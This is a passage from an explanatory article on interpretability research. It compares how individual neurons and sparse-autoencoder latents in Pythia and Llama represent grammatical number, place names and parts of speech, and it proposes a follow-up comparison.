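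Neuron 4140 is the best candidate for a category neuron. Arora and colleagues describe it as firing on plural nouns across languages, including "ADCs" and "EVs" in English and "sinimi" in Russian. A neuron that responded only to a final "-s" would not fire on the Russian word. But "sinimi" is a form of the adjective for "deep blue", so "plural" may be a better label than "plural noun".

The neuron's score at "near", the preposition after the subject, supports the same conclusion. It was 0.039, about a third of the score at the subject. A neuron's score can be nonzero only if its activation differs between the two sentences, so this neuron's activation at "near" must depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. The neuron seems to track the grammatical number of a nearby noun as well as that of the current word. Its automatic descriptions are only partly helpful. The one for positive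 activations refers to words for qualities or categories, and only the one for negative activations mentions a plural ending.

The label for neuron 11158 is even less helpful. The neuron has the highest score in the circuit, but its strongest English examples are of "it", a word that doesn't appear in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". The neuron may respond when a singular verb is expected, and "it" is a particularly strong cue for one.

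Arora and colleagues also studied names, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For the Dallas question, they found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They grouped two of these under "Dallas", but one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. As with the athlete neurons in Pythia, neurons that help the model process a name don't have to be specific to that name.

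One neuron in the circuits fires on "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing its activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions.

### Do these results conflict?

The results mostly answer different questions, because each comparison holds different things constant.

| Comparison | Held constant | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and random mixtures in Pythia | Model, layer, text, number of candidates | Directions |
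| Small and large Pythia models | Training data, labels, general design | Number and size of layers |
| SAE latents for different tags | Model, layer, text, autoencoder | Tag, and with it frequency and number of words |
| Noun and verb uses of a word | Model, layer, written form | Part of speech, and usually context |
| Neurons and SAE latents in circuits | Model, sentences, scoring method, ablation | Type and number of units |

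The polysemantic neurons in Pythia are compatible with the small circuits in Llama. The agreement sentences all have one of four simple forms and contain no fragments of German words, so a neuron that also fires on such fragments could belong to a small, accurate circuit and still have low precision on ordinary text.

The group sizes are not comparable either. The 498 latents cover 17 tags at one layer, while the 200 neurons are involved in one grammatical choice across all 32 layers. The smaller number of neurons therefore isn't evidence that neurons represent parts of speech more compactly than SAE latents do.

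The results conflict with the view that SAE latents are clean units and neurons are not. Bondielli and colleagues found groups of overlapping latents rather than a single latent per tag, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of latents were no smaller than circuits made of neurons. Neither study compared the best neuron for a tag with the best latent for it. A researcher could do so by training an autoencoder on one MLP layer's activations, then measuring the precision and recall of the best neuron and the best latent for proper nouns on the same new text. Since an autoencoder usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons, the comparison should also include as many random mixtures of neurons as there are latents.
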